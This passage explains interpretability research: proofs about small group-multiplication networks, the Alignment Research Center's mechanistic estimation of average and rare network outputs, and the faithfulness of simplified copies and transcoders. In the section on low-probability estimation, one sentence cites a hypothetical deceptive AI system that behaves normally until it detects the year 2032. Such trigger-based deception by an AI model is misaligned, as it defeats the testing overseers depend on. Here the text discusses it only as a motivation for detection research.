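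Wu and colleagues add that each shuffle rearranges a small set of points. For the standard representation, these are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. The network measures each point's height along some direction. For every ordered pair of points, it has a neuron that gives the difference in height if the first point is higher and zero otherwise.

For this representation, the formula for a possible answer's score simplifies to a constant minus 5/4 of the total distance by which the leftover shuffle raises points. The leftover shuffle is what remains of the answer after undoing the two input shuffles. If the heights are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the constant is 5. The right answer leaves nothing over, so no point rises and it scores 5. Any other answer leaves a shuffle that raises at least one point by at least 1, so it scores 3.75 or less. The margin is 1.25 for all 14,400 pairs,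 because the score depends only on the leftover shuffle.

This account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Their networks learned the standard representation more often than another with matrices of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the standard one needs at least 5 points and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 10 points and 100 neurons. Across all the representations, the networks more often learned those that need fewer points.

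### Judging an explanation by a proof

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used a method from an earlier 2024 paper by Gross and others. A good explanation should make it easier to prove that the network performs well. The test is a program that receives the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a percentage that the network's accuracy is guaranteed to reach. It works in four steps:

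- Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
- For each input, calculate a minimum for the idealised network's margin.
- For each input, calculate how much the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce that margin.
- Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

The real network must be right on every input counted, for the same reason that an error below 0.19 is harmless in the example with a modulus of 7. The program checks the explanation against the weights, so a false explanation can produce a low guarantee but never one above the true accuracy.

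The guarantee alone is not enough, because running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy without any explanation. The proof must also be compact, meaning it takes less computation than checking every input. Wu and colleagues' account saves time because the idealised network has the same margin everywhere, so the program only has to run it once.

Wu and colleagues tested 100 networks trained to combine shuffles of five cards. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average and gave an average accuracy of 100%. With the coset account, the program guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. With their own account, the program took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. They could not get a useful guarantee from the representation account.

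The average guarantee was 50.4%, but the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and close to nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues looked inside the networks and found that 45 did not fit their account. In some of these, the direction for measuring heights varied between neurons, and in others some pairs of points had no neuron. For the 55 that did seem to fit, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

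All the networks had the features that the two earlier accounts describe, so neither account would have revealed this difference. The intervention tests might not have revealed a problem either. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew the coset account could not describe, the results pointed in the same direction as before.

A guarantee of 0% doesn't show that an explanation is false. The guarantee has to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out, and Wu and colleagues say their program for cosets may have allowed for too much. In their view, a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, while a low one is only weak evidence against it. With interventions, a failed prediction is strong evidence against an explanation, but a successful one may also fit rival explanations.

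These proofs saved about a second and a half per network, and the accuracy of a network with 14,400 inputs can easily be found by checking every input. The method would be more valuable for networks with too many inputs to check. The time saved grows with the size of the group, because the time to check every input rises with the cube of the number of group elements, while the time for the proof rises with the square. For modular addition, Yip and colleagues (2024) found a way to bound a network's error in time proportional to the network's size. Their method treats the ReLU neurons as estimating the area under a curve. Mechanistic estimates are a related approach that aims for an accurate figure without a guarantee.

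### Many explanations of one small network

Wu and colleagues combined two accounts into one that explained more, but some rival accounts may do equally well on every standard test. Méloux and colleagues looked for such cases in networks small enough to try every possible explanation of a given kind. They borrow a term from statistics and call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests.

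One of their networks computes XOR, like the tiny network with activations a and b, but it has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They first looked for circuits that could do the task alone and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in these circuits as logic gates and found 25 explanations that matched the activations exactly.

Méloux and colleagues also chose an algorithm first and then looked for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms, which match the two diagrams of the tiny network. Swapping activations in the tiny network ruled out the "only left on, or only right on" diagram, but in the larger network both algorithms passed. They counted each place where an algorithm fit as a separate version and found 159 versions with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

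Each version makes predictions only about swaps in the neurons it uses, so all 159 can be right about their own swaps even if none describes the whole network. Any version that covers the relevant neurons is enough to predict a particular swap. But a perfect score doesn't prove that the network uses only that algorithm, so predictions about the rest of the network that assume it does may be wrong.

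Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that a network can have several explanations. One option is to accept them as long as they predict behaviour or help people control it. Another is to use stricter tests or combine several kinds of test.

Testing more inputs may not settle which circuit better explains a network. In 2026, other researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons on XOR and again found several circuits that were right on all four inputs. They compared the circuits with the full network on slightly noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10). The two leading circuits did about equally well in both tests when the training data had included noise. When it had not, one did better on the noisy inputs and the other on the distant ones.

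The noise mattered because it showed the network more of the space around the four inputs, where training otherwise left its answers largely unconstrained.

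## Estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, studies mechanistic estimates, in which a network's average behaviour is deduced from its weights instead of measured by running it on sample inputs. ARC aims for estimates that are usually close to the true value, without the guarantee that a compact proof provides.

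The black-box baseline is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the outputs. With N independent inputs:

average squared error = variance of the output ÷ N

If the variance is 1, a hundred runs typically leave an error of 0.1, and ten thousand runs leave an error of 0.01. ARC considers an explanation good if it gives an estimate at least as accurate as sampling would with the same amount of computation.

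### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that a good enough explanation always exists. Under this matching sampling principle, every type of network has an estimation method, and every setting of the weights has a short explanation, that together meet three conditions:

- The method takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
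- Its average squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what 1/ε² samples would achieve.
- It is mechanistic.

Here ε is the tolerance the user chooses, and an explanation is short if its length is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the weights. So far, nothing prevents the explanation from containing the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into a context and a remainder, such as the first and second halves of a prompt. The explanation must be written before the method receives a random context and estimates the average over all remainders. With enough possible contexts, no short explanation can list all the answers.

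The third condition is less precise. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, says that the organisation has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The working rule is never to assume that a network behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network almost never answers "yes", but it answers "yes" on all 100 inputs that someone tries. A person relying on sampling would conclude that it always answers "yes". With 2ⁿ possible inputs, the mechanistic estimate of the fraction of "yes" answers would be only 100/2ⁿ, until someone found a reason in the weights to expect "yes" on the other inputs.

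This rule discards evidence that is normally very good, because ARC is interested in cases where samples mislead. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive AI system that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Knowing a network's structure can also greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and the weights show that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

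ARC's argument for the principle is that a surprising average must have a cause. For example, a simple calculation might predict that a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs answers "yes" half the time, when the true figure is 49%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. Perhaps different parts of the circuit share inputs, which makes them correlated, and an explanation can include this fact. Or perhaps only ten inputs matter, and the circuit answers "yes" on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The 49% then has no deeper cause, but an explanation can include which ten inputs matter, and checking all 1,024 combinations gives the exact average. These examples make the principle plausible but don't prove it.

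An explanation of this kind is meant for an algorithm to use, so it could be as long as the network and just as hard for people to follow. The first condition also leaves out the computation needed to find the explanation. In another version of the principle, a second algorithm builds the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. Sampling would take far less computation to estimate a single ordinary average. The extra computation makes more sense for very rare events, or when there are many questions to answer about the same network.

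### Cumulant propagation

ARC has come closest to its goal with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks like the tiny one with activations a and b. Their networks had random weights and many neurons in each layer, and the inputs came from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

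Their method describes the activations in each layer by cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, and they are all zero if it is one. Cumulant propagation works through the network as follows:

- Write down the cumulants of the inputs. The averages are 0, the variances are 1 and the rest are 0.
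- Multiply by the first layer's weights. The cumulants of a weighted sum follow exactly from those of its parts.
- Apply ReLU. The exact result depends on the whole distribution, so the method uses an approximate formula based on the cumulants it tracks.
- Repeat for every layer and report the average of the output.

A small example shows how each order of cumulant helps. Take one standard normal input x and let:

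- a = max(0, x)
- b = max(0, −x)
- output = max(0, a + b − 1)

Since a + b is the size of x without its sign, the output is the amount by which that size exceeds 1. Its true average is 0.167. In the first layer, a and b each have an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so a + b − 1 has an average of −0.202. If a quantity has a bell-curve distribution with average m and standard deviation s, its average after ReLU is:

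s × φ(m/s) + m × Φ(m/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. Since b is zero whenever a is positive, their covariance is −0.159 and the variance of their sum is 0.363, so the formula gives 0.153. If we ignored the covariance, the variance would be 0.682 and the formula would give 0.238.

The sum is also lopsided, because it is never negative but occasionally large. Its skewness g, the third cumulant divided by s³, is 0.995. The leading correction for skewness, −(g/6) × m × φ(m/s), adds 0.013.

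| Cumulants in the estimate | Estimated average | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Averages and variances | 0.238 | 0.072 too high |
| Covariance as well | 0.153 | 0.014 too low |
| Third cumulant as well | 0.165 | 0.001 too low |

### Why random weights suit the method

Even for a single ReLU, the average and variance of the input don't always determine the average output. If the input is standard normal, the output averages 0.399. If the input is +1 or −1 with equal chance, it has the same average and variance, but the output is 1 or 0 with equal chance and averages 0.5. The third cumulant is zero for both inputs, so correcting for it changes nothing. The fourth is 0 for the normal input and −2 for the ±1 input, but correcting for it raises the estimate for the latter only from 0.399 to 0.432.

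Random weights usually prevent this problem, because each neuron adds many small and nearly unrelated contributions. Suppose a neuron receives 100 independent values of +1 or −1, each with a weight of 0.1. The sum again has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, but its distribution is close to a bell curve. After ReLU it averages 0.398, almost exactly what the bell-curve formula predicts.

Training could instead set one weight to 1 and the rest to 0, for instance because one of those values marks a fact that the task depends on. The true average would then be 0.5, but an estimate based on averages and variances would still be 0.399. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that particular higher-order departures from a bell curve can matter much more in a trained network, so the method would have to track them.

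Random weights also justify leaving out terms in the ReLU formula that contain powers of the covariance between two neurons. At width 256 (256 neurons per layer), covariances between different neurons are on the order of 1/√256, or about 0.06, and squaring that gives only 0.004. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which is around 1 and doesn't shrink when squared, so Wu and colleagues handle repeated neurons separately. When they removed this step and a related one, making the networks wider no longer reduced the error.

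### Results for wide random networks

One run of a network with n neurons per layer takes about n² multiplications per layer. Wu and colleagues prove that, at a fixed depth, their fastest algorithm reaches an average squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n faster than sampling, which takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions rather than ReLU, and it applies only when the target squared error is at most about 1/n².

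For example, in a network of width n, tracking covariances takes about as much computation as n runs of the network and gives a squared error of about 1/n². Sampling would need about n² runs to reach the same error. At width 256, that is 256 runs' worth of computation instead of 65,536, ignoring constant factors.

Constant factors matter in practice, so Wu and colleagues also tested the method on random ReLU networks of width 256. They ran each network on about 17 billion inputs to measure the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 10 at most. However, the comparison counts operations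 rather than running time, and the Alignment Research Center says that its unoptimised programs often take longer to run than sampling.

The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input was above 3, so the average became a probability. Their third-order method used about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. For events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695, its typical error was under 30%. It beat every baseline until the events were almost 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

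Wu and Hilton had studied rare outputs in trained transformers, whereas these networks were random. But the experiment shows that an approximate description of the activations can capture events that sampling would almost certainly miss.

### Errors that build up with depth

Each ReLU step adds some error, which carries into the next layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order of cumulant that the method tracks. With third-order cumulants, doubling the depth would multiply this bound by eight. Sampling doesn't accumulate error across layers because every run of the network is exact. At width 256 with eight hidden layers, the cumulant method did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

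The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a public competition on this problem in 2026. Contestants receive the weights of random networks and a computing budget, and have to estimate the average value of each neuron in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that ARC's methods break down as depth grows, but ARC strongly expects the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

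That expectation failed in the first main phase. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower to help cumulant methods compete.

| Networks | Width | Hidden layers | L/n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment by Wu and colleagues | 256 | 4 | 1/64 | Cumulants beat sampling by 10 to 100 times |
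| Challenge, Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Best methods tended to use sampling |
| Challenge, Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Open until 17 October 2026 |

If the conjectured formula is right, Phase 2 returns to the depth-to-width ratio at which the method did well. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reported ranking about tenth in this phase with third-order cumulant propagation. Success in Phase 2 would support the theory for wide networks but would not solve the problem of depth.

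*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that the gain from the organisers' third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at a depth of 4 to 1.3 at a depth of 32. It also reports that one contestant found that errors in the estimated averages carried over from one layer to the next at about the same size, so they accumulated. Another found that errors from different layers partly cancelled.

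This cancelling makes the method hard to repair. Suppose one layer adds an error of +0.020 and the next adds −0.018, leaving +0.002. If someone corrects only the first layer, the final error becomes −0.018, nine times as large as before. Several contestants found that corrections inside the network made the final estimate worse. But some of their evidence against third-order corrections at the last step came from a wrong sign in the formula rather than from cancelling. In the earlier small example, the wrong sign would have changed the estimate from 0.153 to 0.140 instead of 0.165.

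Multiplying the covariance method's estimates by 0.992 cut their squared error to about a third, so much of the error was a small overestimate shared across networks. The contestant fitted the factor of 0.992 to data, and nobody has derived it from the theory.

An estimate that is too inaccurate to use by itself can still improve sampling. One contestant calculated averages for the sixth layer from the weights, compared them with the averages in a sample, and used the differences to correct the estimate for the last layer. This reduced the error by a factor of 2.39 on new networks. By contrast, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* replaced a covariance-based method with a sampler that scored 23 times better.

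The survey covers only entries whose makers described them publicly, and the makers of the top entries on the Phase 1 leaderboard had published nothing. A better mechanistic method could therefore exist, although the organisers' account of the best entries makes this less likely.

### AlgZoo and the second-largest number

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights each. ARC has spent the most time on those that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step.

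The smallest of the three that ARC describes has 10 weights, two activations and a list of two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a version built by hand that never makes a mistake. After the first number, x, its activations are:

- p = max(0, x)
- q = max(0, −x)

After the second number, y, they become:

- p′ = max(0, y − p + q)
- q′ = max(0, −y + p − q)

Since p − q is always x, p′ is max(0, y − x) and q′ is max(0, x − y). The first position's score is p′ − q′ and the second's is q′ − p′. For the list 3, 1, p′ is 0 and q′ is 2, so the second position has the higher score, 2.

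In the trained network, the second position's score minus the first's is a₀x − a₁y, where the positive numbers a₀ and a₁ depend on which ReLUs are on. If we plot x against y, each combination of active ReLUs covers a wedge with its point at the origin. In four of the six wedges, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, which contain the line x = y, a₀ and a₁ should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048.

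The network therefore changes its answer along a line that is slightly tilted. The tilt is about half of 1/2,048 of a radian, and it causes mistakes on both sides of the origin, so the mistakes cover an angle of 1/2,048. A full circle is 2π radians, and normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction:

error rate ≈ 1 ÷ (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the measured error rate. The calculation takes a handful of steps, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for similar precision. The calculation also predicts that mistakes occur only when the two numbers are nearly equal, which a sampled average wouldn't show.

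### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center also has a stricter test, which is whether an explanation leaves any coincidence unexplained. Surprise accounting measures coincidences in bits. A check with an even chance of coming out as it did counts as one bit, and a match to within one part in 2,048 counts as 11, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. The total is the surprise of the facts in the explanation plus any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy given the explanation.

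| What the explanation relies on | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 weights, and whether 4 of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| A match to one part in 2,048 in each of two wedges | 22 |
| Remaining surprise about the accuracy | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

How strongly training selected the weights can also be measured in bits. If one in a thousand random settings of the weights did as well as the trained network, selecting such a setting would take about 10 bits. ARC says that researchers fully understand a network when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection. Training could then have produced every coincidence in the explanation. If the total surprise is larger, the explanation treats some facts as separate accidents when they probably have a common cause.

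For the 10-weight network, ARC says that 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection done by training, because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal in both wedges. ARC did not measure this amount, so the match is a judgement. The only firm limit it gives is the number of bits needed to store the weights, which would be 320 at 32 bits per weight.

The same method would fail on a network that reads a longer list, because the number of regions to check grows exponentially with the number of steps. Both the surprise and the computation would soon be far too large.

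### Larger networks in the same family

The second network has 32 weights and takes three numbers as input. Parts of it are nearly mirror images of one another, and ARC used these approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately. The resulting estimates are about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, but is less sure of that than it is for the smallest one.

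The third has 432 weights, 16 neurons and a list of ten numbers. After rescaling the neurons, the researchers recognised what several of them do:

- Neuron 2 holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, or zero if all of those are negative.
- Neuron 4 holds roughly how much the latest number raised that maximum.
- Neurons 1 and 6 each hold roughly the maximum with one earlier number left out, minus the latest number.
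- Neuron 7 holds roughly the overall maximum minus the latest number.

For example, after the list 3, 5, 4, neuron 7 holds 5 − 4 = 1. Neuron 6 leaves out the 5, so it holds 4 − 4 = 0. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest. The new maximum is then the second-largest number, which the network has to find.

This looks like good progress towards an explanation. ARC used the idea to hand-build a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have many connections and no clear role. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and ARC has not worked out how the errors in these descriptions affect the answer.

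| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of a network built by hand | Accuracy estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% | Nearly exact |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | None that matches sampling |

If someone used the hand-built network as a model of the trained one and predicted an accuracy of 99%, they would be wrong by 3.7 percentage points. Testing the trained network on 33 random lists would typically give an equally close estimate. ARC does not make the 99% prediction, but the comparison shows that a list of recognisable features may add little to a crude baseline.

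The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has challenged other researchers to find a method that matches sampling on the 432-weight network. The test adds noise to the weights and averages the squared error over the altered networks, to prevent success by luck. ARC says success on most of its larger networks would be a major breakthrough.

### Criticism and replies

The gap between random networks and trained ones has attracted the most criticism. One contestant asked what knowledge supported ARC's bet that methods for random networks would lead to methods for trained ones. An ARC researcher replied that the evidence for the broader principle was mainly examples where it seems to hold, a lack of convincing counterexamples, and philosophical reasoning, and that the choice of research plan was a judgement call.

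Another researcher at ARC argued that trained networks still contain the randomness they started with. Interpretability researchers often explain part of a behaviour and then find that the rest depends on messy details. A good theory of random networks might make those details manageable. The researcher added that if no adequate method exists even for random networks, ARC wants to find that out soon and abandon the project.

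Several people wanted the competition to include trained networks. ARC replied that contestants could use a lot of computation beforehand to fit a predictor of averages from weights, and that mechanistic methods would struggle to beat this predictor. That is a sensible reason to leave trained networks out, but it also means that a learned predictor may be harder to beat than sampling, at least when someone has many similar networks to learn from.

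Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what it does with each input. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this way, studying the finished network would be no better than running it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to avoid this problem by observing training and recording each new structure as it forms. It compares the plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the first case and each training step is an update. So far it has results only for the first case. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem involving structure of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

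Peter S. Park's argument about irreducible systems is less of a problem for the matching sampling principle. He doubts that anyone can predict an advanced agent without running it, but the principle allows enough time for many runs. It requires only that the estimate be as accurate as one based on those runs.

Real inputs are another difficulty, because no formula describes the text that people send to a language model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes learning the distribution of inputs from examples while still analysing the network mechanistically. It reasons that training may have shaped the network to look good to its makers, but nothing comparable has shaped the inputs. ARC has spent very little time on this part of the problem.

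### What an average leaves out

As with the tiny network, an explanation's errors can cancel in an average but remain on single inputs. Suppose an explanation of the 432-weight network predicts its accuracy of 95.3% exactly. The network gets 470 out of 10,000 lists wrong. If the explanation predicts 470 mistakes, but all on lists the network gets right, it is wrong about 940 lists.

The accuracy results for random networks involve a second average, over the weights. A method can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about a few networks. This matters less for a random network, which is unlikely to be one of those few. But training selects weights for their effects, so a trained network may belong to a group that is extremely rare among random ones.

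ARC narrows the first average by using contexts. If the context is most of a prompt, the estimate averages over only the possible endings, so it is more informative about how the network will respond to that prompt. If the context is the whole input, there is nothing left to average over, and a single run of the network gives the exact answer.

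## Simplified copies that match a network on familiar inputs

A mechanistic estimate describes a network's behaviour across many inputs at once, whereas a simplified copy of the network produces an answer for each input. Researchers can study the copy's simpler parts to explain the network, and check whether the two give the same answers. Friedman and colleagues examined how well such copies match the network when the inputs change.

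### Matching brackets

Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on a language made up entirely of brackets. Each closing bracket has to be the same type as the most recent bracket that is still open, so "([])" is a valid sentence and "([)]" is not. There were 20 types of bracket, and the training sentences nested them at most 10 deep. They scored the networks on the harder closing brackets, those at least ten positions after the brackets they match.

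Each network had two layers, each with a single attention head. The first layer roughly computes the depth at each position, which is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. After "([]", for example, the depth is 1. The second layer looks back for the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. In this example, that bracket is "(", so the network predicts ")".

To find this bracket, the second layer gives every position two vectors of 32 numbers. The key describes what the position contains, and the query describes what the position is looking for. The better a key fits a query, the more attention that position gets. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

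- Fewer dimensions: keep only the few directions in which the keys and queries vary most.
- Clusters: sort the keys and the queries into groups, and replace each vector with the centre of its group.
- One-hot attention: give all the attention to the position that fits best, where the network would spread it over several.

The first two depend on data, because the researchers calculated the directions and groups from 1,000 training sentences. The third changes only the network. The researchers then compared the copies with the originals on sentences that differed from the training data in various ways.

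| Test sentences | Network's accuracy | Copies with fewer dimensions or clusters | Copy with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pattern of opening and closing, new choice of bracket types | Perfect | Agree closely with the network | Agrees closely |
| New pattern | Nearly perfect | Agree less | Agrees closely |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Agree less | Agrees less and is slightly more accurate |

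With only four of the 32 dimensions, a copy gave the same answers as the network on nearly 100% of the familiar patterns. On new patterns the network was still almost perfect, but the copy's answers often differed. Anyone who used the copy to predict the network's behaviour there would have expected far too many mistakes. A black-box baseline that always gives the right bracket would have predicted the network's answers much better.

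The familiar patterns were also short, with at most 30 brackets, but length does not explain the whole difference, since agreement was also lower on short sentences with new patterns. Almost any fresh sentence from the training distribution has a new pattern, and in an appendix Friedman and colleagues report nearly the same results for these sentences as for long sentences with new patterns. So the copy that looked perfect on the familiar set was unreliable even on ordinary sentences from the distribution it was fitted to.

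### Why the copies went wrong

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the copies with fewer dimensions or clusters keep coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, but lose some of the detail that separates one depth from another. For example, the next closing bracket after "([{" should be "}". A copy that kept only whether each depth was odd or even might confuse depth 3 with depth 1 and predict ")". It would not have this problem after "([", which has only one open bracket at an odd depth and one at an even depth. The real copies made similar errors on short sentences with new patterns, where they tended to look too far back by an even number of positions.

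A copy with eight dimensions also did badly on sentences at depths 11 and 12, where the network still performed adequately. The researchers had chosen which directions to keep by looking at sentences no more than 10 deep, so directions that the network uses only at greater depths would have seemed unimportant. The copy's mistakes resembled the network's up to depth 10 but not beyond, so the copy could help explain only some of the network's errors.

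One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction, making the network look better than it was. Suppose the correct partner is a "(" and the network gives it 40% of its attention, with 30% going to each of two "[" brackets. If the answer depended on the total attention to each bracket type, the network would wrongly answer "]", because the two "[" brackets together get 60%. The one-hot copy would give all its attention to the "(" and answer correctly. At greater depths, the networks often did spread their attention too widely, even when the correct bracket got the largest share, and the copy missed the resulting errors.

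A user therefore can't correct for simplification with a general rule, such as assuming that the real network always does better than its copy. Neuroscientists have had similar difficulties with simple test inputs. Early retina research used bars and grids, which could not have revealed the cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

### Predicting computer code

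Friedman and colleagues repeated the comparison on transformers with four layers and four attention heads per layer, which they trained to predict the next character in Java programs. They tested these networks on Java with deeper nesting and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They made each simplified copy by reducing the dimensions of one attention head, then counted how often the copy and the network predicted the same character. They included only characters that the network predicted correctly, so this doesn't test whether a copy makes the same mistakes as the network.

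Agreement was consistently higher for Java than for the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, possibly because the next bracket in human-written code can often be predicted from the nearby text.

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar languages also depended on what the network had to predict. It was small for spaces and Java's reserved words, which can usually be predicted from nearby text, and larger for more algorithmic predictions, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the program. When Friedman and colleagues kept only 16 of 64 dimensions in one head, the simplified copy agreed with the original network on repeated names 75% of the time for Java and as little as 61% for an unfamiliar language. The head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the same text and copies what came after it.

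Fitting the simplified parts to more varied data might close some of these gaps. But a feature that accounts for little of the variation between vectors can determine the answer on unusual inputs, and a method that keeps only the largest variations may discard it. These networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. They expect simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

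### A feature for something the layer never memorised

Researchers can also replace a layer's whole calculation with a transcoder, which is trained to predict the layer's output from its input. Its units are called features, and training penalises their activity so that only a few are active at once. Researchers can often label a feature with a single concept, which is harder to do for the original neurons because many respond to several unrelated things.

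*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can predict a layer's output by the wrong method. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, calls the note preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence. His layer computes the absolute value of each number in a list. It needs two ReLUs per number, one for positive values and one for negative ones. When each number in the training data was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1, the transcoder found the same two ReLUs per number.

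Olah then repeated one input many times in the data, with its first three numbers set to 1 and the rest to 0. When this input made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that recognises it and produces the whole output in one step. The layer has no such feature and processes each number separately, as it does on every other input.

A simple version of such a feature is:

f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

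The transcoder adds f to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated input, f is 1, so all three outputs are correct, and if any of the three numbers is zero, f is 0. A single active feature can therefore replace three, which lowers the penalty on activity. In Olah's trained transcoder, the features for the three separate numbers had also shifted so that they stayed off on the repeated input.

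A transcoder can invent a feature like this only if an input recurs in its training data and training penalises active features. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, the product of the two determined whether the feature appeared, so heavy repetition could make up for a weak penalty. If the layer had memorised the input, as language models very likely do with some of their training data, the same feature would be a correct description. We cannot tell from the output on that input whether the layer memorised it.

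### Comparing responses to small changes

A small change to the input can show the difference. Suppose only the memorising feature is active in the transcoder, and someone lowers the first number from 1 to 0.9.

| First three numbers of the input | Layer's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

The Jacobian is the grid of numbers giving how fast each output changes with each input. For these three numbers, the layer's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on the matching input. The transcoder's Jacobian has ones in all nine places. Six entries differ by 1, so the total squared difference is 6.

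Jacobian matching adds this difference to the transcoder's training loss. A full comparison would take an enormous amount of computation, so Olah proposes nudging the input in a random direction and comparing the two responses. Averaged over many directions, this gives the same penalty up to a constant factor. In his example, Jacobian matching removed the memorising feature, although the features for the three numbers were still slightly off.

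A transcoder could keep the training penalty on feature activity low by using features that have large weights but activate only weakly. These features can still change the Jacobian a great deal. Olah found that it helps to use a penalty that is closer to a count of the active features.

Matching a layer's Jacobian exactly may not be desirable. Researchers think that language models represent more concepts than they have neurons, by spreading each concept over neurons that it shares with others. When one concept is active, the layer also responds weakly to changes in other concepts that share its neurons. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian exactly would have to reproduce these side effects too. There is therefore no exact target, and researchers have to decide how close the match should be.

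Olah also gives a reason to expect only limited differences between a larger network and a copy in which transcoders replace its layers. Each transcoder must reproduce the output of its own layer, so the copy must pass through the same intermediate states as the network. Two sorting programs can produce the same list by different methods, but if their memory contents must match after every step, they are probably using the same method.

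This is a much stronger requirement than matching final answers. But the transcoder in Olah's example met it on the repeated input despite using a different mechanism, because the difference was within a single step. And the states have to match only on the inputs used to train the transcoders.

### Replacement models of language models

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied this approach to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. Replacing the MLP layers with these features gives a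 replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers.

The features reproduced the MLP outputs with a normalised error of about 11.5% in the research model and 21.7% in Haiku. When the replacement model runs by itself, these errors can build up because each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from earlier layers. The best replacement for the research model predicted the same next token as the original about 50% of the time.

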